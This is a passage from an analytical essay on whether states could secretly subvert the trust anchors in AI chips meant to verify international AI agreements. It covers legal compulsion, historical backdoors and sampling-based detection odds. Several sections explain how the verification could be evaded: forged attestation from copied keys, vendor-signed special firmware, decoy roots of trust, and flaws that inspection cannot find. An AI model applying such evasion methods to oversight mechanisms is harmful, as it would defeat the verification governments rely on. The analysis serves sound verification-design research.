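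This is a strong argument for the review that Aarne and Petrie propose, in which the designers must justify every choice. Reviewers of Dual_EC_DRBG could have insisted on constants from a public procedure that let nobody choose *d* first. But such a review works only if the designers take part and the reviewers have the power to reject a choice.

### What open designs settle

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend such designs for a "guarantee processor", a separate chip that would monitor an AI processor from inside the same sealed casing.

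Publishing a chip's design gives an inspector plans to compare with the silicon and lets researchers in any country look for flaws. Aarne and Petrie add that commercial chip firms compromise on security testing because they are racing to release products, and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge the result. An open project that took its time could do better, although the existing ones have limited resources.

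Even if an anchor's design is published, inspectors must confirm that the factory built that circuit on the particular chip, which raises the imaging problems already described. They must also confirm that the circuit does the job it appears to do. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not functionally connected to the rest of it. A second, secret circuit might then answer the verifier's requests. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to trace the connections around the anchor, which means examining more than the open part of the chip.

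Openness also does not rule out subtle flaws. For small components, formal verification offers some help by proving mathematically that a design behaves as its specification requires. Programmers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009. Baker and colleagues describe the technique as laborious and hard to apply to complex designs, so a small anchor is a much better candidate than a whole AI processor. Even then, the proof would not reveal flaws in the specification itself. A flawless implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG would meet its specification, including the suspect constants.

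Aarne and Petrie expect checking to work best for software, firmware and the logical design of a security chip. They are less confident about physical defences such as tamper-resistant casings, where the science is less established and formal proof is harder to apply. A subtle weakness in the casing might therefore be harder to find than one in the logic it protects.

### Keys and updates

A microscope cannot show whether someone copied a chip's private key when the chip was given its key, because copying leaves the chip unchanged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats key copying as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone with a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They could also sign false training counts.

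A secretly signed firmware update might leave a trace, but only temporarily. A verifier with its own list of approved hashes would detect an unfamiliar hash. But because NVIDIA both signs the H100's firmware and supplies its reference values, it could approve a special version for selected machines and add that version's hash to the reference values. If the operator then restored the ordinary firmware, a laboratory that later received the chip would find nothing unusual.

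Baker and colleagues list ways to check that the right firmware stays in place. A hardware counter that can only go up could advance whenever the chip ran without approved firmware, or the verifier could send requests at random times and demand a fast answer. Neither would expose a special version of the firmware that had a valid approval, so it matters who approves firmware. Giving that role to a party the verifier chooses would mean revoking the vendor's signing authority. Cryptographic systems commonly support revocation, which also limits the harm from a key known to be stolen.

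Revocation helps less when someone has secretly copied a chip's identity key, because nobody knows there is anything to revoke. The H100 stores that key in fuses, so the owner cannot simply install a new one. It would be better for each chip to generate its own secret after delivery, with representatives of both governments present, and never release it. The secret would then depend on the chip's random number generator. Becker and colleagues altered that component, and Dual_EC_DRBG was meant to serve the same function. The governments could mix in random numbers of their own, but they would still have to trust the circuits that combined the numbers and stored the result.

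### Checking a designer nobody trusts

Baker and colleagues describe a four-step procedure for a chip whose designer is as suspect as its factory. The maker discloses the design, the verifier confirms that the disclosure is authentic, experts search the design for weaknesses, and the parties deal with any that are found.

Disclosure is the step chip firms are most likely to resist. Baker and colleagues suggest that the commercial loss may be smaller than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips. A firm could also use technology that lets others test its design without copying it. But Baker and colleagues note that such technology is secure only on equipment the verifier already has other reasons to trust, so it cannot provide the first trusted machine. Details that help Beijing check an American chip would also help an American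 operator look for ways to fool it. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish some details and keep others secret.

To confirm that the disclosure is authentic, laboratories would strip and scan a random sample of chips. They would check that the silicon matches the disclosed layout, and that the layout matches the disclosed circuit with nothing added. They could also check the layout against the circuit by rerunning the design tools, but the tools may not produce identical output twice, and running them on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

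The start-up code, which is the first code the chip runs, also needs physical inspection. Malicious firmware can misreport its own contents, as Thompson's compiler did, so Baker and colleagues propose that a laboratory scan the memory that holds this code. This avoids the regress at one important point, because the laboratory reads the code from the silicon with its own instruments instead of relying on the chip to report it.

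The sample can also reveal false performance figures. Suppose a verifier estimates the size of a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran. If each chip is 20 per cent faster than its maker claims, a run that appears to use 10^26 operations uses 1.2 × 10^26, even though every key and signature is genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with familiar ones for a rough check, or scanning the circuits and measuring the clock speed for a precise one.

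Checking the disclosed design itself for backdoors is harder. Baker and colleagues rely on formal verification of small components, ordinary design tests, and outside experts who try to break the system. They mark formal verification, attacks by experts, scanning and circuit checking as technically ambitious. None of these methods would have shown whether anyone knew the secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG, although a good reviewer would have objected to its constants.

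They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and roots of trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for storing keys, despite its high security certification. The iPhone's start-up protections have held up better, since publicly known methods for breaking them now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

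These flaws were apparently accidental, and they bear on premise 1 in two ways. Outsiders can find serious flaws in closed products without the maker's help, so they can partly check a rival's chip. But these flaws had survived the makers' own tests, and sometimes certification, so a deliberate flaw disguised as a mistake could also survive for years. If somebody found it, the maker could plausibly call it an accident.

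Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip verification could probably be circumvented unless a major effort is made to secure it, perhaps including replacing the chips, though they allow that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. That estimate covers chips already in use. A government negotiating over future chips would have more room to demand designs that it could inspect.

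What a laboratory could establish depends on the stage at which the subversion took place:

| Stage | Possible subversion | What inspection can show | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A weakness in the circuits or the permanent start-up code | With full disclosure, functions that the specification does not call for, and choices that the designers cannot justify | A subtle flaw that looks like a mistake, or a secret relationship between constants |
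| Fabrication | Extra circuits, swapped cells or altered doping | With the layout file, added circuits and most swapped cells at 28 nm and above; altered doping with special imaging | Look-alike cells under ordinary imaging, and changes to chips outside the sample; nobody has published comparable tests on the densest processes |
| Keying | A copy of the chip's secret, or misuse of the vendor's signing key | Nothing on the chip; observers and factory records may show who had access | The copy, and any false report signed with it |
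| Updates after sale | Special firmware, with a valid signature, for selected machines | An unfamiliar hash, if the verifier keeps its own list and checks while the firmware is running | Firmware whose hash the vendor has added to the reference values, or that the operator has already removed |

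## Whether a state can make its firms cooperate

Some subversions that a laboratory cannot find, such as a copied key or specially signed firmware, need help from inside the maker. Premise 2 is that the maker's state can get this help and keep it secret.

A state could get what it wants from a firm in four ways. It could give the firm an open legal order, which the firm can contest in public. It could give a secret order that the firm must obey and may not mention. It could pay or persuade the firm without any order. Or it could bypass the firm by stealing a key, recruiting a single employee or tampering with goods on their way to the customer.

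Most of the public argument concerns legal orders, because anyone can read a statute. But governments wrote many of these statutes to collect data. To support premise 2, a law would have to let the state demand a changed product or the use of a signing key, and require the firm to keep the demand secret.

### American law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best-known American law of this kind. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes it as a power to make US communications and cloud providers hand over the calls, emails and internet messages of foreigners the government believes are abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the general rules once a year. The agencies then send directives to individual providers without court approval for each target. A provider must give "all information,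 facilities, or assistance necessary" to obtain the communications and keep the operation secret.

The word "assistance" might cover changing a product. In answers to Senator Ron Wyden that became public in 2017, intelligence officials said they could ask a provider to weaken its encryption without first going to the court, but that the government had never sought a court order forcing a provider to do so. No published ruling settles what the word covers.

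In April 2024 Congress widened the group of firms that must help, after the surveillance court ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, was not a communications provider under the law. The definition now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only against the kind of company in that case, but the statute does not contain that limit. The Texas data centre in the example would almost certainly fall within the definition, and NVIDIA probably would for any cloud service it runs. It is less clear that NVIDIA would be covered as a designer of processors, since it normally has no access to a machine after selling it.

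Even read broadly, section 702 is for collecting foreigners' communications. It does not let the government disable a rival's chips. Nor does it let the government make a firm sign a false count of an American developer's training, which is what the official in Beijing has most reason to fear.

Section 702 also lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection continues because the court approved another year of it in March. That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, and providers are still legally required to comply. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*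 reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not greatly reduced collection, but he wanted a quick renewal so that firms would not start refusing. By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. The lapse gives rivals little reassurance, since Congress could restore the power at any time.

The main public test in the United States of whether a court can make a firm write new code came in 2016. The FBI held a locked iPhone used by one of the attackers in the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. In February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system without the features that stop people from guessing the passcode. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple refused,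 estimating that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks and arguing that Congress had never given courts this power. The government withdrew its request in March, when an outside party found another way into the phone. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile rejected a similar request in a drug case, and no appeals court has ruled on the question.

The dispute depended on Apple's signing key, because an iPhone runs only an operating system that Apple has signed and the FBI could not write its own version without the key. In a footnote to its March 2016 brief, the Justice Department explained that it had not asked for Apple's source code and private signature because it expected Apple to object to that even more, but it offered to take them instead if Apple preferred.

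A court had already made a smaller firm give up its private keys. Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas used by Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013. That summer the government demanded the keys that protected all of Lavabit's traffic. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied them as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, which he did two days later. He then closed the company, and a gag order kept him from explaining why.

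Both cases arose from criminal investigations of particular people, and neither shows that a court would let the government use a vendor's key to deceive foreign customers. But the Lavabit case shows that an American firm may have to hand over a private key and say nothing about it. That makes it the more worrying precedent for a trust anchor, because copying a key leaves the chips unchanged.

### Chinese law

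Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets about it that they learn. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* quotes two further provisions. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies "request" necessary support from organisations and citizens, and Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted premises, question people and collect files. The Chinese verb translated as "request", *yaoqiu*, can also mean "require", and Du and Yu (2020) translate the provision as "may require".

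Many foreign readers conclude that Chinese firms must cooperate with the state. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that Article 7 makes cooperation compulsory "for all Chinese everywhere". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws might also compel the Chinese employees of American firms to help. On that view, China could have some influence over an anchor that an American firm designed partly in Shanghai.

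The 2017 law changed less than this suggests. Murray Scot Tanner, writing that year for Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that earlier statutes already let officials enter premises, examine records and question staff. He considered the Counterespionage Law of 2014 the closest parallel, but far more defensive.

Jeremy Daum, a scholar at Yale Law School who runs a website of translated Chinese statutes, argued in 2019 that commentators had read too much into Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. The provision is one of the law's general principles, and it calls for cooperation "in accordance with law", not obedience to any demand. But Daum did not conclude that Chinese firms were free to refuse. His article, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, argued that the government's hold over firms does not depend on this statute.

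Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, filed a more reassuring opinion with the US Federal Communications Commission, a 2018 declaration by two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers had examined China's intelligence, counterespionage, anti-terrorism and cybersecurity laws, and concluded that none of them authorised the government to order an equipment maker to plant a backdoor. They also pointed to provisions that protect the lawful interests of firms and individuals.

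Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, criticised the declaration in 2019 as advocacy for a client. His deeper objection was that it addressed whether a statute authorised such a demand, when a foreign buyer needs to know whether Huawei could refuse one. Statutory limits protect a firm only if a court will enforce them against the security services, and Clarke found no reason to expect that.

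Clarke seems right about which question matters. That question also makes the distinction between "request" and "require" less important, since a firm may be unable to refuse a request from an agency it cannot take to court. There is no public record of a Chinese firm contesting an intelligence demand before a judge.

Article 7, read literally, is broader than section 702. It is not limited to communications or data, so "support" could include altering a chip or handing over a key, although the article mentions neither. Other Chinese laws are more specific. The Anti-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to provide the security services with technical interfaces and decryption. The Cryptography Law of 2019 bars the officials who regulate commercial encryption from demanding source code. This gives a chip firm some protection from its regulator, but it is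 not clear that the rule binds an intelligence agency.

China also has a public rule that could help its spies more than a secret order would. Since September 2021, firms that sell network products in China have had to report any security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. If the state learns about accidental flaws early, it has less need to order firms to create deliberate ones. American agencies have had a similar advantage through cooperation. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft told them about flaws in its software before releasing fixes.

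Secrecy is easy to enforce in China. Article 7 imposes a duty of silence, and the Swedish National China Centre (2025) describes a newer category of "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but whose release might have harmful effects. The category leaves firms unsure what they may disclose.

### British law

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 comes closer than section 702 to specifying a change to a product. It lets the Home Secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval, give a company a technical capability notice. The human rights group Liberty (2026) describes these notices as secret orders that compel a firm to change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. The change may include removing encryption that the firm has applied. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* adds that recipients are under gagging orders.

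In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts files in Apple's iCloud storage so that even Apple cannot read them. A later court filing stated that the order covered iCloud customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple withdrew the setting from British users instead of weakening it. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Apple said it had never built "a backdoor or master key" for any product and never would.

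A judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounts what followed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the judges rejected the Home Office's argument that even confirming a notice would damage national security. The notice's content remains secret, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Among other things, the tribunal will decide whether the power extends to interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers (Stanciuc 2026,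 *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

The Act applies to telecommunications operators, a term that covers many online services. It probably does not cover a company that only designs processors, such as Arm, the British firm whose designs NVIDIA uses in some of its chips. So even this Act covers altered services more clearly than altered chips, and it does not mention signing keys.

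Australia has passed a wider law, the Assistance and Access Act of 2018. It covers firms that make or supply components for communications equipment, and it lets the government require them to build new capabilities. The government may not demand a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but it may demand a weakness confined to a particular target's technology. An AI chip in a foreign data centre might not count as communications equipment, but another state could easily write a law without that condition.

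### Crypto AG

The longest documented subversion of a security product needed none of these laws. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed this in February 2020, after obtaining an internal CIA history of the operation.

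The arrangement grew out of a friendship between the founder, Boris Hagelin, and an American codebreaker. In the 1950s Hagelin agreed with him to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and the CIA later paid Hagelin for it. In 1967 the company brought out an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the owners' names.

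The agencies weakened the algorithm, the set of rules that turned a message into cipher text, rather than adding a transmitter or a master password. The output still looked random, but it had patterns that let American and German codebreakers read the messages far more quickly. The company made secure machines for some friendly governments and weakened ones for the others. During the 1980s roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines.

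Only a few managers knew, and other employees came close to finding out. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, suspected the link with German intelligence and had apparently repaired the machines on visits to Damascus. The company dismissed him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. In the late 1970s a new engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm that the NSA could not break. The company built 50 machines with it before managers stopped production.

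Customers had suspicions too. Argentina complained after the Falklands War of 1982, but a company representative persuaded it that the main machine was sound. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing of the operation, and held him for nine months. He later voiced his suspicions publicly, and several countries suspended their contracts. The Baltimore Sun published a detailed account of the NSA's role in 1995. The company denied everything. The BND had sold its share in 1993, but the CIA kept the business going until 2018, about 48 years after the purchase.

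This strongly supports premise 2, but the evidence for the conclusion is mixed. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's ties to the West. Their caution was justified, and it fits the prediction that rivals will refuse such a product. But Iran resumed buying soon after it released Bühler, so a government with good reason for suspicion can still rely on its adversary's equipment.

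Crypto AG's Swiss nationality also misled people. A customer who checked only which state had legal power over the company would have found neutral Switzerland and missed the two states that controlled the algorithm. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about their control since 1993. If a trust anchor came from a neutral country, its owners would therefore deserve scrutiny as well as its government.

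### Where Dual_EC_DRBG came from

The evidence about Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with the two suspect constants, points to a softer method. The NSA helped write the standard. In 2004 John Kelsey of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked a contractor, Don Johnson, where the constant *Q* came from. Johnson answered that *Q* was in essence the public half of a key pair. He said a neutral procedure could have generated it instead, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

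In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The standards institute immediately advised against using the generator, and later withdrew it. Nobody has published the secret number *d*, and the NSA has never admitted holding it. But an honest agency had no obvious reason to prevent a neutral choice of constants, so the NSA most likely wanted the backdoor.

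A state that publishes a weak method still needs firms to adopt it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA, a leading American security firm, had accepted $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its software toolkit for programmers. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened a product. Both accounts could be true, because a firm that trusts a government's advice can spread a backdoor without realising it. A chip designer might do the same with a circuit that a government recommends.

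An intruder was also able to take over the weakness from whoever planted it. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of *Q*. In 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls. Researchers then established that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. A state that plants a weakness in its own firms' chips therefore risks a rival taking it over.

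### Parcels and stolen keys

Another leaked NSA document, from 2010, describes how staff intercepted shipments of routers and servers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret site, installed surveillance implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Photographs published in 2014 show workers opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive wrote to President Obama to protest, and the firm later offered to ship to addresses that hid the real customer.

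This method suits targeted subversion because the agency chooses the parcel. It works less well on an anchor inside a processor, because workers with a few hours and simple tools cannot rebuild a circuit, and attestation would probably expose firmware that lacked a valid signature. But they could add a device elsewhere on the board, or swap the whole processor for one altered in advance.

Thieves can also attack the keying stage. In 2015 The Intercept reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into the networks of Gemalto, a Dutch company that was the largest maker of SIM cards. Each card holds a unique secret, written during manufacture, that protects the phone's calls. According to leaked documents, the agencies collected these secrets in bulk as card makers sent copies to telephone companies. Gemalto accepted that an attack had probably happened, but said it could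 not have led to a massive theft of keys. Any copy of a trust anchor's secret that left the factory would be exposed to the same kind of theft.

In 2023 a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that let people into their email accounts. It read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The State Department noticed unusual activity in its own logs. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Someone in Beijing with NVIDIA's signing key could likewise forge attestation reports that Washington would accept.

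No case of a Chinese firm rigging hardware for its government is as well documented as Crypto AG. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had arranged for subcontractors to add tiny chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has produced one of the boards. The lack of a well-documented case is weak evidence that Chinese firms haven't rigged hardware, because much of what the public knows about American operations comes from leaks, unsealed court papers and a free press, which are much scarcer in China.

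### Courts, insiders, customers and refusals

Courts may make it harder for a state to subvert its own firms, but American cases suggest that they offer foreign customers limited protection. American firms can challenge government orders in court, as Yahoo did in 2008 over a directive under the law that preceded section 702. Yahoo lost, and the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that gave analysts access to Americans' messages without the approvals the law requires, but it still authorised another year of collection. IBTimes UK reports that the government had not published the ruling by late October, more than a month after the legal deadline. The court's objection also concerned Americans' privacy, so it gives a Chinese customer no protection.

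Insiders do talk, as Snowden showed. Britain's secret notice to Apple, which involved an unwilling foreign company and annoyed an ally, came out within weeks. According to Stanciuc, the tribunal found that officials had briefed newspapers about it with authorisation from ministers, senior officials or advisers. The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior members of the US administration. Crypto AG was different because the few people who knew were willing participants, and those who guessed had no documents. A secret is therefore much easier to keep when few people have to know, and a single engineer could copy a key.

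Firms also fear losing sales. The Cipher Brief argues that China's intelligence law damaged Chinese business by making foreign governments suspicious of every Chinese company, and in 2025 China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors. The fear of losing sales gives a chip firm a strong reason to resist its own government, and gives the government a reason not to ask. But it deters a firm only if the firm is involved and expects to be found out. Crypto AG kept trading for more than two decades after the Baltimore Sun's account.

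Refusals are the best evidence against premise 2, and Apple has refused twice, once in each country. Both refusals became public because Apple contested an order or visibly withdrew a service. A firm that complied with a secret order would do neither, so we cannot tell from the known refusals how often firms comply. Apple may also be better able to refuse than a firm like Lavabit, whose sole owner gave up its keys, because Apple is one of the richest companies in the world and has customers who care about privacy.

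### Whether the fear needs a law

None of the best-documented subversions depended on a legal order. The CIA bought Crypto AG, RSA signed a contract, NSA staff opened parcels and hackers stole keys. So it would do little to reassure Beijing that section 702 does not cover chip design, or Washington that Article 7 means "request". Laws matter more for what a firm can do after it receives a demand. An American firm that objects has a real prospect of a hearing, and sometimes of telling the public, while a Chinese firm has much less chance of either.

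That difference justifies a somewhat higher estimate of *p* for a Chinese anchor when the state orders an unwilling firm to cooperate. It matters little when the firm is willing or the state uses theft, and the American record gives Beijing good reason for suspicion. The evidence therefore supports Premise 2 well for all three countries as a claim about what a state can do. The premise is weaker as a claim that states have routine power over any firm, because large companies have resisted and some secrets have come out quickly.

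Theft complicates the whole argument, because a state can steal a company's keys without having legal power over it, as Britain's reported attack on a Dutch firm and Storm-0558's attack on an American one illustrate. American agencies could therefore subvert a Chinese anchor, though they would find it harder than subverting one made at home. Premise 2 works best as a claim that the maker's state can subvert an anchor more easily than its rivals can. The maker's state has friendly managers, staff with security clearances and control of the local post, while its rivals mostly have to break in.

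Making the chips in Taiwan exposes them to a second government's influence without removing the American government's. TSMC receives a chip's layout but not the reasoning behind it, so it has no basis for objecting to a weakness that an American designer has hidden there. Beijing therefore has to count both risks. If it puts the chance of subversion at 5 per cent in design and 2 per cent in fabrication, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one has occurred is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 6.9 per cent.

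Beijing also has reasons to doubt that Taiwan would act as a check on Washington. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, and in 2020 American export rules led TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, then one of its largest customers. TSMC now also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, where American law applies to the factory directly. Washington, in turn, worries about Chinese interference, because China has long recruited spies in Taiwan and a chip plant employs thousands of people who could be recruited.

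## Detection odds and deterrence

A government that can make a firm subvert an anchor may still decide the risk is too high. Premise 3 is only that rivalry gives the maker's state a reason to cheat, and governments never do many of the things they have some reason to do. They also have to consider how likely a rival is to find out and how it would respond.

### A cheater who fears exposure

Cryptographers call an opponent who thinks this way a covert adversary. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied parties who want to compute something together without showing each other their data, as bidders do in an electronic auction. Earlier researchers had mostly designed for one of two opponents. A semi-honest opponent follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious opponent does whatever it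 likes. Protection against semi-honest opponents needed little computation but was weak, and protection against malicious ones was usually too slow to use.

Aumann and Lindell placed a covert adversary between the semi-honest and malicious ones. It will break the rules unless it expects the other side to catch it. They thought this described many commercial, political and diplomatic dealings, where nobody can assume honesty but the parties can't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

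The guarantee in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* includes a number, ε (epsilon), called the deterrence factor. If one party cheats, the others detect it with a probability of at least ε. Cheating can still succeed, so the guarantee works only if the cheater finds that risk of detection too high. An earlier version of the paper points out that some cheaters will accept a one-in-a-million chance of exposure. A definition that covered only cheaters who take no risks would not protect against them.

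One of their procedures is a spot check. One party prepares ten scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens nine at random, inspects them and uses the tenth. A cheater who corrupts one copy escapes detection only if the other party keeps that copy, so the chance of detection is about 90 per cent. Chip inspection is similar, because a laboratory destroys some chips to learn about the rest. But nobody can afford to destroy nine chips in ten, and a laboratory may open a chip and still not find what is hidden in it.

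*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, applies the concept of a covert adversary to an AI agreement between states such as the United States and China. A state that has to keep its cheating secret can't try again after every failure, as an attacker who doesn't mind exposure can, because one failure may reveal the whole plan.

### When cheating stops paying

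Let *G* be what the maker's state gains if nobody detects the subversion, *L* what it loses if somebody does, and *d* the chance of detection. These are the cheater's stakes, whereas the calculation for premise 4 used the relying state's. The cheater expects to gain

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*.

This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a government's loss is four times its gain (*G* = 1, *L* = 4), a detection chance above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. If a government's loss is only a quarter of its gain (*G* = 1, *L* = 0.25), the chance has to exceed 80 per cent. An inspection with a 50 per cent chance of detection would therefore deter the first government but not the second.

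The calculation assumes that an exposed cheater loses the gain as well as suffering the penalty. Aumann and Lindell's strongest definition does the same, and they remark that bank robbers have less to fear if they may keep the money after their arrest. If the cheater keeps the gain, cheating leaves it worse off on average only when *d* > *G* / *L*. For the first government the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The second would cheat even if exposure were certain, because the penalty is smaller than the gain.

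Whether a cheating state keeps its gain after exposure depends on the harm. A state that uses a hidden weakness to copy its rival's model still has the copy. A state that trains a forbidden model and hides it with false reports also keeps that model, unless the agreement provides a way to make it delete the files. But a hidden off switch is of little use once the rival has found it and removed the affected chips.

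### How many chips to open

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a small random sample of finished chips, for example one in 1,000. Call the sampling rate *r*. Each chip then has a chance *r* of going to the laboratory and a chance 1 − *r* of missing it. If the maker's state has altered *n* chips, and inspectors select each chip independently, all *n* miss the laboratory with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance that the laboratory receives at least one altered chip is

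1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000 and 1,000 chips have been altered, the chance of sampling at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the correct figure, but their footnote describes the formula as the chance of sampling none of the altered chips, which is about 37 per cent.

The laboratory also has to recognise the alteration. If an examiner spots it in half of the altered chips sampled, each altered chip has only a 0.0005 chance of being both sampled and recognised. The chance of detecting at least one of 1,000 altered chips falls to 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39 per cent. That still deters a government with a 20 per cent threshold, but neither this chance nor the earlier one deters a government with an 80 per cent threshold.

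| Altered chips | Chance of detection if the examiner recognises every altered chip | Chance if the examiner recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

These odds are good against cheating that needs many altered chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a state that hid a large training run by altering its chips would have to alter thousands. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model may require only one compromised device. Inspectors would have to open a fifth of all the chips to have a 20 per cent chance of finding it.

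Sampling itself is cheap. For a stock of four million H100s, one in 1,000 is 4,000 chips, worth about $120 million at the $30,000 each implied by Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate. Detailed imaging costs much more, and Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to image only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten, they would check only one chip in 10,000 for flaws that only imaging can reveal, and their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 chips with such flaws would drop to about 10 per cent.

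### Flaws that a larger sample misses

The figure of 39 per cent is right only if the examiner's misses are random, so that each altered chip in the sample gives another chance of detection. In practice, a method often reveals one kind of flaw and never reveals another. Suppose there is an even chance that the maker's state has picked a kind the laboratory can detect. The chance of detection is then half of 63 per cent, or about 32 per cent, and even a very large sample cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

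If the laboratory cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, the chance of finding it is zero no matter how many chips are sampled. For example, opening every chip would not reveal that someone had copied the keys.

Examining more chips also adds almost nothing when the subversion is class-wide, because every unit has the same weakness. Detection depends on the examiner's skill, time and access to the design. However, researchers everywhere can study a class-wide flaw for as long as the product is in use. The maker's own state may also be running the same chips, and a rival could take over the weakness, as the intruder in Juniper's firewalls did.

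Sampling helps detect targeted subversion if the sample comes from the chips under suspicion. If Beijing worries about false reports from the Texas data centre, inspectors have to open chips from that data centre rather than chips that Chinese firms have bought. The operator must not know in advance which ones they will take.

Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished chips to customers at random. Suppose one customer takes a tenth of a factory's output, and the maker's state wants that customer to receive 1,000 altered chips. Under random allocation the state would have to alter about 10,000 chips, and a sample of one chip in 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one altered chip. Random allocation would also make it harder for the state to direct altered chips to its own data centres.

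A laboratory may not be able to run every test on every chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017) models a manufacturer that chooses which type of alteration to make and a buyer that chooses which types to test for. If the buyer tests for the right type, it finds the alteration and the manufacturer faces a penalty, which may include losing the contract and damage to its reputation. A buyer that cannot run every test should keep its choice unpredictable. If there are four types and it can test for only one, announcing the test in advance lets the manufacturer choose another type and escape detection every time. Choosing at random gives a 25 per cent chance of detection on each altered chip the buyer tests, which is enough to deter a government whose threshold is 20 per cent.

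### A backdoor saved for a crisis

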